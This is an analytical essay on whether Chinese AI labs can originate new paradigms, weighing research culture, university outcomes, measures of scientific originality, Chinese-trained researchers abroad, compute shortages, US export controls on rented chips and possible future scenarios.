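Nathan Lambert, the American researcher who visited Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, thought their working habits suited work on large language models very well. He reports in Interconnects that many core contributors were students. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose author joined the same trip, describes internships of one or two years in which students have the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. The average age is in the mid-20s, and most interns went to Chinese universities and have never studied abroad. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. He thinks students have an advantage in a field whose main methods have changed several times in a few years, because they learn quickly and have no old methods to defend.

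Building large models also takes patience. Much of a model's quality comes from small improvements to its data, architecture and training, and if these are independent, their effects multiply. For example, 46 improvements of 2 per cent each would make training about 2.5 times as efficient (1.02⁴⁶ ≈ 2.5), which is the gain Moonshot claims for K3 over K2. A 2 per cent improvement brings a researcher little recognition, and many such improvements come from tedious work such as cleaning data. Improvements can also conflict. A change that helps with mathematics may make the model worse at writing, and the team may then have to drop it, even if it was a brilliant colleague's idea.

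Lambert found Chinese researchers more willing to do unglamorous work and less concerned with personal credit. He had heard that laboratories sometimes have to pay off a top researcher who keeps complaining that the final model left out an idea, and he mentions rumours that such rivalries wrecked Meta's Llama team. If these accounts are true, researchers' modesty gives a laboratory a technical advantage.

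The same modesty could make it harder to develop a new paradigm. A new approach often does worse at first than one that thousands of people have refined, so somebody has to keep defending it while the results look poor. A team that readily gives up ideas for the good of the next model may give up the new approach too. But Chinese researchers can be persistent. DeepSeek kept working with GRPO after modest early results, and used it to train R1 a year later.

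At the more academic laboratories Lambert visited, many leaders talked about creating a more ambitious research culture. Some technical leaders doubted that this would happen soon, because it would require redesigning education and incentives, which they considered too big a change for current economic conditions.

An employee of one of the laboratories replied to Lambert in the comments on Interconnects that tribalism among Chinese laboratories was real, and that Lambert might have missed it because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor. The employee agreed that China's engineering culture helps with execution and fast iteration, but wasn't convinced that this was enough to build superintelligence. In the employee's view, that would also require people who can think about society, politics and morality, and in practice an engineering mindset and power often push such thinking aside.

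This is one anonymous comment, but it points to a weakness in Lambert's evidence. A guest on a short visit sees hosts at their most polite and can easily mistake good manners for a lack of ego. Another commenter made a more testable claim, that Chinese researchers tend to stay within their own fields because Chinese universities offer much less general education than American ones. If so, Chinese papers should draw on fewer distant disciplines than American ones.

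### What students gain and lose at university

New computer science and electrical engineering students in China did about as well in critical thinking as new students in the United States, and much better than those in India and Russia. If preparing for the gaokao made people worse at thinking for themselves, these students should already show it. *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021) reports tests of more than 30,000 undergraduates in China, India and Russia, with American results for comparison. The critical thinking test measured whether students could build a valid argument, evaluate evidence and understand consequences, according to Stanford SCCEI's *University Education in China*. The new students in China were also ahead of the Indians and Russians in mathematics and physics.

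Chinese students' critical thinking hardly changed in the first two years of university and then declined, while American students' improved a great deal. In mathematics and physics, the Chinese students made no progress or fell back in the first two years. The fuller version of the study, *Skill levels and gains in university STEM education* (2021), shows that the losses were concentrated at ordinary universities. Critical thinking there fell by 0.505 standard deviations in the last two years (95 per cent confidence interval 0.330 to 0.681), and mathematics by 0.333 in the first two. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.505 takes an average student to about the 31st percentile of the original group. At elite universities, students' skills did not change significantly in the first two years.

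Prashant Loyalka attributes the pattern to incentives. In Times Higher Education's *Many science courses 'fail to improve critical thinking'* (2021), he says that Chinese students are virtually guaranteed to graduate on time. A degree is therefore weak evidence of what a student learned, so employers judge applicants by which university admitted them. Students conclude that getting in matters more than doing well there. In Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Study finds Chinese students excel in critical thinking. Until college*, he says that they also arrive exhausted. The gaokao may therefore do harm mainly by making the next four years matter so little. Universities could change that by failing students who don't work, and employers by testing what graduates know.

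This study can't settle the question of invention, because someone can be good at finding flaws in other people's arguments without having good ideas of their own. Final-year students may also have made little effort on a test that didn't affect their degrees, so part of the decline may be a loss of interest rather than skill.

Other studies of Chinese students' critical thinking disagree. Qu, Chang and Fan's *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (2026) combined 79 studies that used a well-known Californian test. The 8,860 participants got an average of 43 per cent of the questions right, or 14 to 15 out of 34, which the test's manual calls "moderate". Scores didn't differ significantly by year of study, so these data don't confirm a decline at university. The paper also cites an earlier review of nine international comparisons, in which Chinese students did better in three and worse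 in two, while the other four had inconsistent results.

AI laboratories recruit mostly from the top universities, and the evidence about those is mixed too. In one of the studies Qu and colleagues cite, 1,042 students at China's best universities took a critical thinking test and scored higher than their American counterparts. In computing, however, *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* found that final-year students at elite American universities scored about 0.85 standard deviations higher than students at elite universities in the other three countries. These results hardly suggest that China's best graduates can't think for themselves, but they don't show whether they are original.

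### How original is Chinese science?

Published research is a more direct measure of invention than student tests. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026) analysed tens of millions of papers published since 1990 and distinguished two ways a country can lead in science.

They call the first "emergence". A computer model maps scientific concepts, placing them close together if the same papers and scientists connect them. When two concepts come very close, the chance that new research will combine them rises more than ninefold. The team looked for clusters of concepts that were drawing together and attracting papers ever faster, then checked where the ten scientists nearest the centre of each cluster worked. A country does well on this measure if its scientists are already near the centre of a field when it starts to grow quickly.

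The second is prescience. A prescient paper combines ideas in a way that looks very improbable when it appears but ordinary a few years later, because the field has moved towards it. A paper that treated proteins as a language might have looked odd in 2005 but would look normal today. The team measured content prescience from a paper's keywords and context prescience from the journals it cites, which show the disciplines it draws on.

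| Measure | China's share of the world total | China's rate per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | the highest | the highest since 2018 |
| Content prescience | the highest | somewhat below the West, but the best of the leading East Asian countries |
| Context prescience | behind the West | far below the US, the UK and the EU |

The results look a lot like Huang's distinction between "0 to 1" and "1 to 10", and the same pattern appears within AI. But Lockhart and colleagues don't think China merely imitates. Its scientists were leading in emerging areas about a decade ago, before China published the most papers, and it takes good judgement to see early which areas will matter. China's biggest weakness is in combining distant disciplines, as the comment about narrow university training would predict. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that Western funding and hiring reward people for crossing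 disciplines and tolerate failure better, but they measured papers, not institutions.

Prestige could explain part of the gap. A paper counts as prescient only if other scientists move in its direction, and they may be more willing to follow a strange idea from a famous Western university. Lockhart and colleagues raise this possibility but note that it wouldn't explain why India does well. India also weakens the argument from schooling, because its engineering entrance exams are famously hard. Japan and South Korea have gruelling exams too, and they share China's weakness, so a hard entrance exam doesn't reliably predict how original a country's research will be.

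*The geography of novel and atypical research*, a 2025 study, seems to contradict Lockhart and colleagues because it found that China produces disproportionately more novel and atypical research than the United States. However, the study is about introducing new combinations of knowledge, while prescience also requires other scientists to adopt them later. Both findings could be true if Chinese scientists try many new combinations but others adopt relatively few, perhaps because the combinations are less useful or because the scientists who introduced them are less well known.

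A third approach uses the disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a = 8, b = 2 and c = 10, the score is (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 10), or 0.3. A score of 1 means that all the later papers counted cite the new paper without citing any of its references.

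Studies that use this index disagree about China. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) finds that Chinese papers are still less disruptive than Western ones on one of its two measures, but that the gap is closing. Lockhart and colleagues find that the share of Chinese papers that are highly disruptive has been falling. Cui and colleagues report that China and India tend to produce more disruptive work than the United States and Britain, because their scientists are younger.

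*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) replies to Cui and colleagues that the index ranks Iraq and Nigeria as the most disruptive countries in science, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their articles. This can happen because a paper gets the highest possible score, (2 − 0) / (2 + 0 + 0) = 1, if it cites only obscure work that nobody else cites and two later papers cite it. The index therefore provides little evidence for or against Chinese originality.

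Prescience is a more convincing measure, and it gives the sceptics some support. But it can't show whether the cause is schooling, funding, prestige or something else, because all of these differ between countries.

### Chinese graduates in other workplaces

One way to separate the effects of schooling from those of the workplace is to look at people who went to school in China and then worked elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which accepts about one paper in five. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six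 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs.

Most of these people presumably went through the gaokao system, and it didn't stop them from doing research that American employers wanted. Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so they aren't rare exceptions.

Qian also gives reasons why they stay. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their researchers have less freedom to try new ideas because computing power is scarce. They are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, so it could spare far fewer people for projects that might fail. But the ten who returned to China were unusually influential. They include Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, another start-up founder, two leaders at big technology companies and five professors.

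Chinese graduates who emigrate may already be more adventurous than those who stay, so they are a poor guide to graduates as a whole. Suppose that 5 per cent of AI graduates like to work on unproven ideas, and that 40 per cent of these go abroad, compared with 10 per cent of the others. About 17 per cent of the emigrants would then be adventurous, but only 3 per cent of those who stayed, even though both groups had the same schooling. Chinese laboratories would seem less inventive partly because many of their most adventurous potential recruits had left. Many emigrants also did their doctorates in America, and may have learned there what their schools in China hadn't taught them.

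ResNet, the 2015 design that introduced residual connections, avoids some of these problems. Its inventors, Kaiming He, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian, had studied at universities in mainland China and Hong Kong and were working in Beijing. At the time, adding more layers to a deep neural network could make it worse, even on the data it was trained on. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total, made networks of over 100 layers practical. Nearly every language model now uses these connections.

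But their laboratory belonged to Microsoft. ResNet therefore shows that people educated and living in China could produce one of the most influential ideas in AI when they worked for an institution that supported such research. Microsoft could choose from the country's best graduates, so ResNet isn't evidence about the average one. But a frontier laboratory needs perhaps only a few dozen inventive people, and China clearly has them. Some also stay. Ten years after ResNet, zhangxinyue (2025) lists Zhang and Ren among leading AI researchers at Chinese companies.

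This evidence points more to institutions than to schooling, though it is hard to be sure, because China's boldest researchers may have been more likely to emigrate. More of the best Chinese researchers now seem to be staying at home. In the 2019 sample, 56 per cent of those with a first degree from China were at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. Chinese institutions' share of all authors in such samples rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022. If emigration was the problem, Chinese laboratories should become more original as this generation gains experience. If they don't, the way the laboratories manage research will be a more likely explanation.

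### Who pays when an idea fails?

An institution can give sensible researchers reason to avoid risks, even if they aren't timid. Suppose a researcher can choose between a safe project, with a 90 per cent chance of improving a model by one point, and a long shot, with a 5 per cent chance of an advance worth 100 points. The long shot is worth 5 points on average and the safe project 0.9. But the long shot fails 19 times out of 20, so anyone who needs a result for the next performance review will choose the safe project. A laboratory with 20 people on independent long shots has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), but to run them it has to keep paying and promoting the people whose projects fail.

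ByteDance shows how pressure to deliver can work against original research. Zhang Chi spent a year in the company's Seed division before moving to Peking University, and describes it in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Nobody bullied the staff. They arrived at about half past ten and had two hours free at midday for a nap. But each team leader was responsible for certain benchmarks, and poor results counted against people in their evaluations. Zhang's mathematics team began as a research group whose only goal was to do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. After it reached the silver-medal standard in 2025, it had to help improve the company's main models, and he found the work increasingly dull. Most of what remained was cleaning data for methods others had already built.

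Zhang attributes Google and OpenAI's better olympiad results to engineering and scale rather than greater ingenuity. He agrees that Chinese companies concentrate so much on catching up that they neglect other approaches, and he expects them to hire academics whose ideas turn out to work. That can save a company money, but it leaves the risk to others. Zhu Wenjia's public warning against shortcuts suggests ByteDance's managers are aware of the danger, but staff will probably pay more attention to their evaluations than to such warnings.

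DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a different approach in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 暗涌 (Waves). He said that the company didn't assign fixed roles and let people form groups around ideas that interested them. Researchers could use the training chips without asking for approval, and if an idea looked promising, the company gave it more people and computing power. For example, latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent several months making it work. Liang added that nobody who worked on V2 had come back from abroad.

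DeepSeek could afford this because its money came from Liang's hedge fund, so no outside investor was waiting for a product. At AGI-Next, Yao praised the company for caring less than others about benchmark scores and more about what was right and how a model felt to use. A founder's description of his own company is bound to be flattering, and DeepSeek may be original because it hires exceptional people. But its V2 team, if Liang is right, consisted entirely of people trained in China, and DeepSeek produced a method that developers in other countries have copied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese schooling rules out invention.

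Universities ought to suit risky research. Zhang says he finds his new job much more interesting because he can discuss new ideas with students and work out how to try them. But he is on the tenure track, so he has only a few years to earn a permanent post. Chinese universities long relied heavily on counts of papers in indexed journals when deciding promotions, which favours projects that are sure to produce a paper. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop using these counts as a direct basis for promotion and to stop paying bonuses for individual papers. Universities can formally adopt these rules while their promotion committees continue to count papers. Young academics in America also face pressure to publish, so this pressure can explain a Chinese disadvantage only if it is stronger in China or if Chinese committees are worse at judging quality.

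Some of the money for basic research doesn't go to basic research either. Huang complains that applied projects have obtained large sums by calling themselves basic research, and that they often produce nothing beyond a paper. He concludes that the government should be careful about spending more, but it could equally choose projects better and judge them over a longer period.

State-backed institutes can avoid some of these pressures. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, where Zhang worked before ByteDance, took a risk. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, doubted that training ever larger models on ever more data was the right way to reach general intelligence. About six divisions, from computer vision to robotics, tried to build systems based on his theory. When ChatGPT appeared, many of the staff didn't believe ChatGPT's approach would work for reasoning or robotics. Within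 a few years, every team was using transformers.

Zhu was willing to disagree with the rest of the field, but the divisions all depended on his own theory. Twenty independent projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If all 20 depend on the same idea, the chance is still 5 per cent. An institute with bold ideas can therefore still explore very little. It also needs researchers who are free to disagree with the director, which is easier if they can get computing power and promotion without the director's approval.

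A change in DeepSeek's funding may soon show how much its originality depends on having unusual backing. The company began looking for outside investors in 2026, and they may want products and revenue sooner than Liang did. If its researchers then turn to safer projects, culture will be a poor explanation for the change, because they will have the same education and many of the same colleagues as before.

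## How do chips and money limit the research Chinese labs can try?

A laboratory without spare chips has to take computing power from its next product to test a doubtful idea, so even an adventurous manager may turn down an experiment that a laboratory with spare chips could try at little risk. Some of what people call Chinese caution could therefore come from a shortage of compute.

### Why inventing takes more compute than imitating

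Inventing a method costs more than copying one, because most new ideas fail and the inventor has to pay to test those too. Labs that adopted GRPO after R1 could be fairly sure it was worth a large training run, and had to pay only for that run and some adjustments.

Researchers keep costs down by testing ideas on small models, but the results don't always carry over to large ones. Muon became unstable at a trillion parameters, whereas GRPO improved R1-Zero much more than the small mathematics model DeepSeek first used it on. A lab that can afford only small tests will waste effort on some methods that fail at scale and drop others that would have succeeded.

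Suppose one hypothetical laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while another has 5 units and uses a fifth. Testing an idea takes half a unit, and each idea has a 2 per cent chance of success. The first laboratory can test 100 ideas, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The second has a twentieth of the compute, but because it uses a smaller share for research, it can test only two ideas, a fiftieth as many, and its chance of at least one success is about 4 per cent.

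A bolder manager wouldn't help the poor laboratory much. If the laboratory also used half its compute for research, it could test five ideas, and its chance of at least one success would rise to 10 per cent. Better judgement would help more. If its researchers could pick ideas that each had a 10 per cent chance of success, two tests would give it a 19 per cent chance. If they could also test each idea with a quarter of the compute, that would rise to 57 per cent.

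At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Alibaba's Lin Junyang estimated that the US has 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba uses most of its compute just to meet delivery demands. He then asked whether innovation happens in the hands of the rich or the poor.

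### How big the gap is

Lin's range looks about right for training and a little high for compute overall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where the world's AI chips have ended up since 2022. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports an estimate of training compute by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and Goldman Sachs's figures for 2026 capital spending. The 2025 spending figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share*.

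| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Training compute | not given | not given | about 16 |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2025 | about $400 billion | about $57 billion | 7 |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | about $764 billion | about $102 billion | 7.5 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

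The gap is wider in training compute than in total compute, as one would expect if Chinese companies have to use most of their chips to serve customers. The private investment ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese state also invests through its own funds. Spending has grown at a similar rate in both countries, but the gap in dollars nearly doubled in a year, from about $340 billion to $660 billion.

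Chinese developers also earn much less from their models than leading American developers do. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies make about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are not profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. This makes it hard for them to commit chips to a project that may show no results for a year.

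The compute gap, like the capability lag, can be measured in time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months worldwide. A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings, so if both countries' compute grows at that rate, China has about as much as the United States had a little over two years ago, although its models are only about six and a half months behind.

According to Heffernan, IFP concludes that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. This probably credits distillation with too much, because Chinese developers also learn from published research and from each other's open models, and they save compute by knowing which approaches have worked. But all of these help a follower more than a leader. A country with a seventh of the compute can stay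 six months behind and still have far too little to explore new approaches on its own.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have obtained them anyway, partly through smugglers. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.)

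Companies could also legally rent chips in other countries' data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train frontier models. It puts that third at 1.2 million H100s, which implies a total of about 6 million. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), from a German investors' website, cites an IFP forecast that China will have only 1.7 million by the end of 2026, 23 per cent of them abroad. The two totals differ more than threefold, although the estimates of the rented share are similar.

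On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule to restrict this renting. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese. Suppliers also need a licence to ship any such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, but according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

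The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which short videos to show, and it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. The exemption may be hard to police. ChinaTalk points out that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting takes place, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, so officials would have to check what that company does with the chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly. In its model, for every 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule blocks, the growth of China's frontier compute falls a little over a month behind by the end of 2028, so blocking half would mean a delay of five or six months.

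The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected centres. Those chips could not pre-train a model with trillions of parameters, which takes thousands of chips working together, but they would be enough for many small experiments. The rule should therefore hinder the first tests of an idea less than the large run that shows whether it works at scale.

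Customers and suppliers reacted within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for chips to rent in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

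Part of the chip shortage is the Chinese government's own choice. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. But Hindustan Times reports that China has effectively blocked H200 imports to make companies use Chinese chips, and that many H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

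### Delayed models

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times) that it was behind schedule. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't have caused much of the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November.

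Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, but Reuters' source said it expects a release to take 12 months or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. These forecasts come from anonymous insiders, but some executives have said similar things publicly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, for example, told analysts that training of the Hunyuan models would slow.

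Companies that only use AI have noticed the US chip restrictions much less than AI labs have. The founder of an education technology firm told AFP that very few developers of AI applications train their own models, and that those who do don't need very powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). If so, the restrictions hold back China's research more than its use of existing models.

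### How far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

Chinese chips are more useful for running models than for training them. A company running a model can give each small group of chips its own users, so a slow chip serves fewer people and a broken one interrupts service for only a few. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

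Until recently, Chinese developers rarely tried to train on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that over 90 per cent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

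Training on Chinese chips has since become possible. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them, and Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of visits to a Shanghai AI conference in July. But the people Graylin met said that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading ones and that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell chips abroad. Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to use Huawei's chips first for running models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and to move their main pre-training last. Reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts.

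Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them, up to 8,192 Ascend chips in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Tom's Hardware lists the upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second and Nvidia's Rubin chip at 50 quadrillion. At those ratings, a full SuperPoD of 950DTs would have the raw speed of about 330 Rubins. Graylin considers such clusters expensive but workable for speeding up training, and much less effective at reducing the cost of running a model.

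Huawei also can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Epoch estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to supply this memory, has started to make a type that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

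The same article cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. This is consistent with Epoch's figures, because Huawei can take most of the Chinese market while making few chips by world standards if Chinese customers can't buy anything else. Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical because it should become clear that year whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

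### The case for scarcity

Many people in the industry think these figures are a poor guide to what Chinese labs can do. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" about a week before Moonshot, a company with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Early testers rated the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that a shortage of chips had forced Moonshot to innovate. She cited Mooncake, a software system the company built to cope with the shortage, and thought that a small lab with taste could greatly reduce the compute a frontier model requires.

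In the invented example, better taste means a higher chance of success per idea, which helped the poor laboratory more than a bigger research budget did. Publishing can help too. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that China's open approach lets its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their limited compute. If six poor laboratories each tested two ideas, with no overlap, and published the results, they would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one success, which all six could use. Open weights also let other companies host a model, which leaves its developer with more chips for research.

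Rich laboratories probably waste compute, because they can test their most promising ideas first and each further test is likely to add less. Even if every idea were equally good, doubling a rich laboratory's tests from 100 to 200 would raise its chance of at least one success only from 87 to 98 per cent. Having plenty of chips also doesn't guarantee a good model. When K3 appeared, Google had reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because the model missed its performance targets, especially in coding.

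However, K3 is weaker evidence for the benefits of scarce chips than it first appears. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has said that Moonshot most likely trained part of it on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to Miller in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. Moonshot's small staff is also better evidence of its talent than of a chip shortage, since 300 people can use a very large cluster. And K3 shows that a company with less compute can follow closely, but not that it can lead, because K3 trailed the best American models at its release.

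Chip scarcity also takes up researchers' time. Graylin calls the scarcity a "managed condition rather than a crisis", but adds that Chinese engineers spend much of their effort adapting models to domestic chips. An engineer who spends three months getting a known method to run on Huawei's hardware has solved a hard problem, but the laboratory has gained only a method its rivals already had.

### What scarcity helps and what it blocks

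Scarcity most helps research into using the scarce resource more efficiently. A laboratory short of memory has a strong reason to compress attention, and can see at once whether it has succeeded. Latent attention and the repeated layers of GLM-5.4 are discoveries of this kind. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 while its much larger successor was late, and says the design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match models with two to three trillion. Small tests of such methods are often informative because a method that saves memory in a small model will usually save it in a large one, though only a larger run can show whether quality suffers.

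Some discoveries need little compute. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips, which any Chinese lab could afford now. A new way to give models long-term memory might also need little compute at first. But scarce compute limits how many competing ideas a lab can try and how soon it can prove that one works on a large model.

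A shortage of chips and money does the most harm to discoveries that appear only at scale. Scaling laws came from training many models of different sizes and comparing them, and nobody could have found them with a few small runs. A lab also can't find out what happens when reinforcement learning runs ten times longer than before without paying for the run, which may well show nothing. A lab that follows others can skip such experiments, because somebody else will publish the answer or release a model that reveals it.

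### Could compute explain what people put down to culture?

Compute alone could account for the lack of a Chinese paradigm. The earlier figure of 25 per cent for missing both reasoning models and agents assumed that Chinese and American laboratories had equal chances. If each country's chance of opening a paradigm were instead proportional to its compute, Epoch's shares of 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China would give American laboratories a (72/82)², or 77 per cent, chance of opening both. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 for training compute would raise that to 89 per cent. The Chinese record would then be the expected result even if Chinese researchers were as bold and original as American ones. The chance of opening a paradigm surely isn't strictly proportional to compute, and the shares were different when these advances began, but the calculation shows that the record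 is weak evidence about culture.

A shortage of chips and money can also cause the caution that people attribute to culture. A manager who can run only two tests will choose the safer ideas, and Lin's colleagues at Alibaba would probably have looked more adventurous with OpenAI's budget.

Two facts are hard to explain by compute alone. First, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the largest stocks of Nvidia chips in China, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot have produced most of the original methods. The big companies have many more customers to serve, so they may not have had much more compute for research, but differences in management seem at least as important. Second, Chinese papers are less prescient than Western ones across science as a whole, including in many fields where research doesn't require AI chips.

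More chips would therefore help only if managers used them for uncertain work. In the invented example, a laboratory that had all 100 units but used only two on unproven ideas could test four such ideas, with an 8 per cent chance of a success.

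## Where could national conditions take Chinese AI?

Scarce chips slow Chinese developers down, American work they can copy speeds them up, and China's factories offer uses for AI that few other countries can match. Depending on which of these matters most, Chinese AI could stay a few months behind American AI, fall further back, take the lead through a new paradigm, or move towards cheap open models, industry and robots. Some of these outcomes could occur together, for example if China trails in language models but leads in robots.

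### Following at a steady distance

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a racing cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It calls this "drafting", which includes distillation, learning which methods have worked, and buying training environments after the price has dropped.

Drafting could explain why the lag has been so stable. Developers have more to copy when they fall further behind and less when they have nearly caught up, so the lag should return to about its usual length after a good or bad spell, as it did in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. ChinaTalk would also add about two months to the usual estimates of the lag, because American laboratories often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese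 ones tend to release theirs quickly.

The new defences against distillation will test this explanation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

Programming may remain an exception. Coding agents usually edit files and run tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer sees each action even if the reasoning behind it is hidden. A Chinese laboratory can record these actions, check which programs work and train on the ones that do. ChinaTalk describes an Alibaba campaign that targeted software engineering and other long tasks with 151 million exchanges, over five times as many as Anthropic had reported for the company in June.

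### When AI speeds up American research

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. At the current pace, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a model that lags by six and a half months has a time horizon about 3.5 times shorter than the leader's. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the same lag would make it about 12 times shorter (2^(6.5/1.8) ≈ 12).

Such a speed-up may have begun. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, as reported in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.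 Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge that part.

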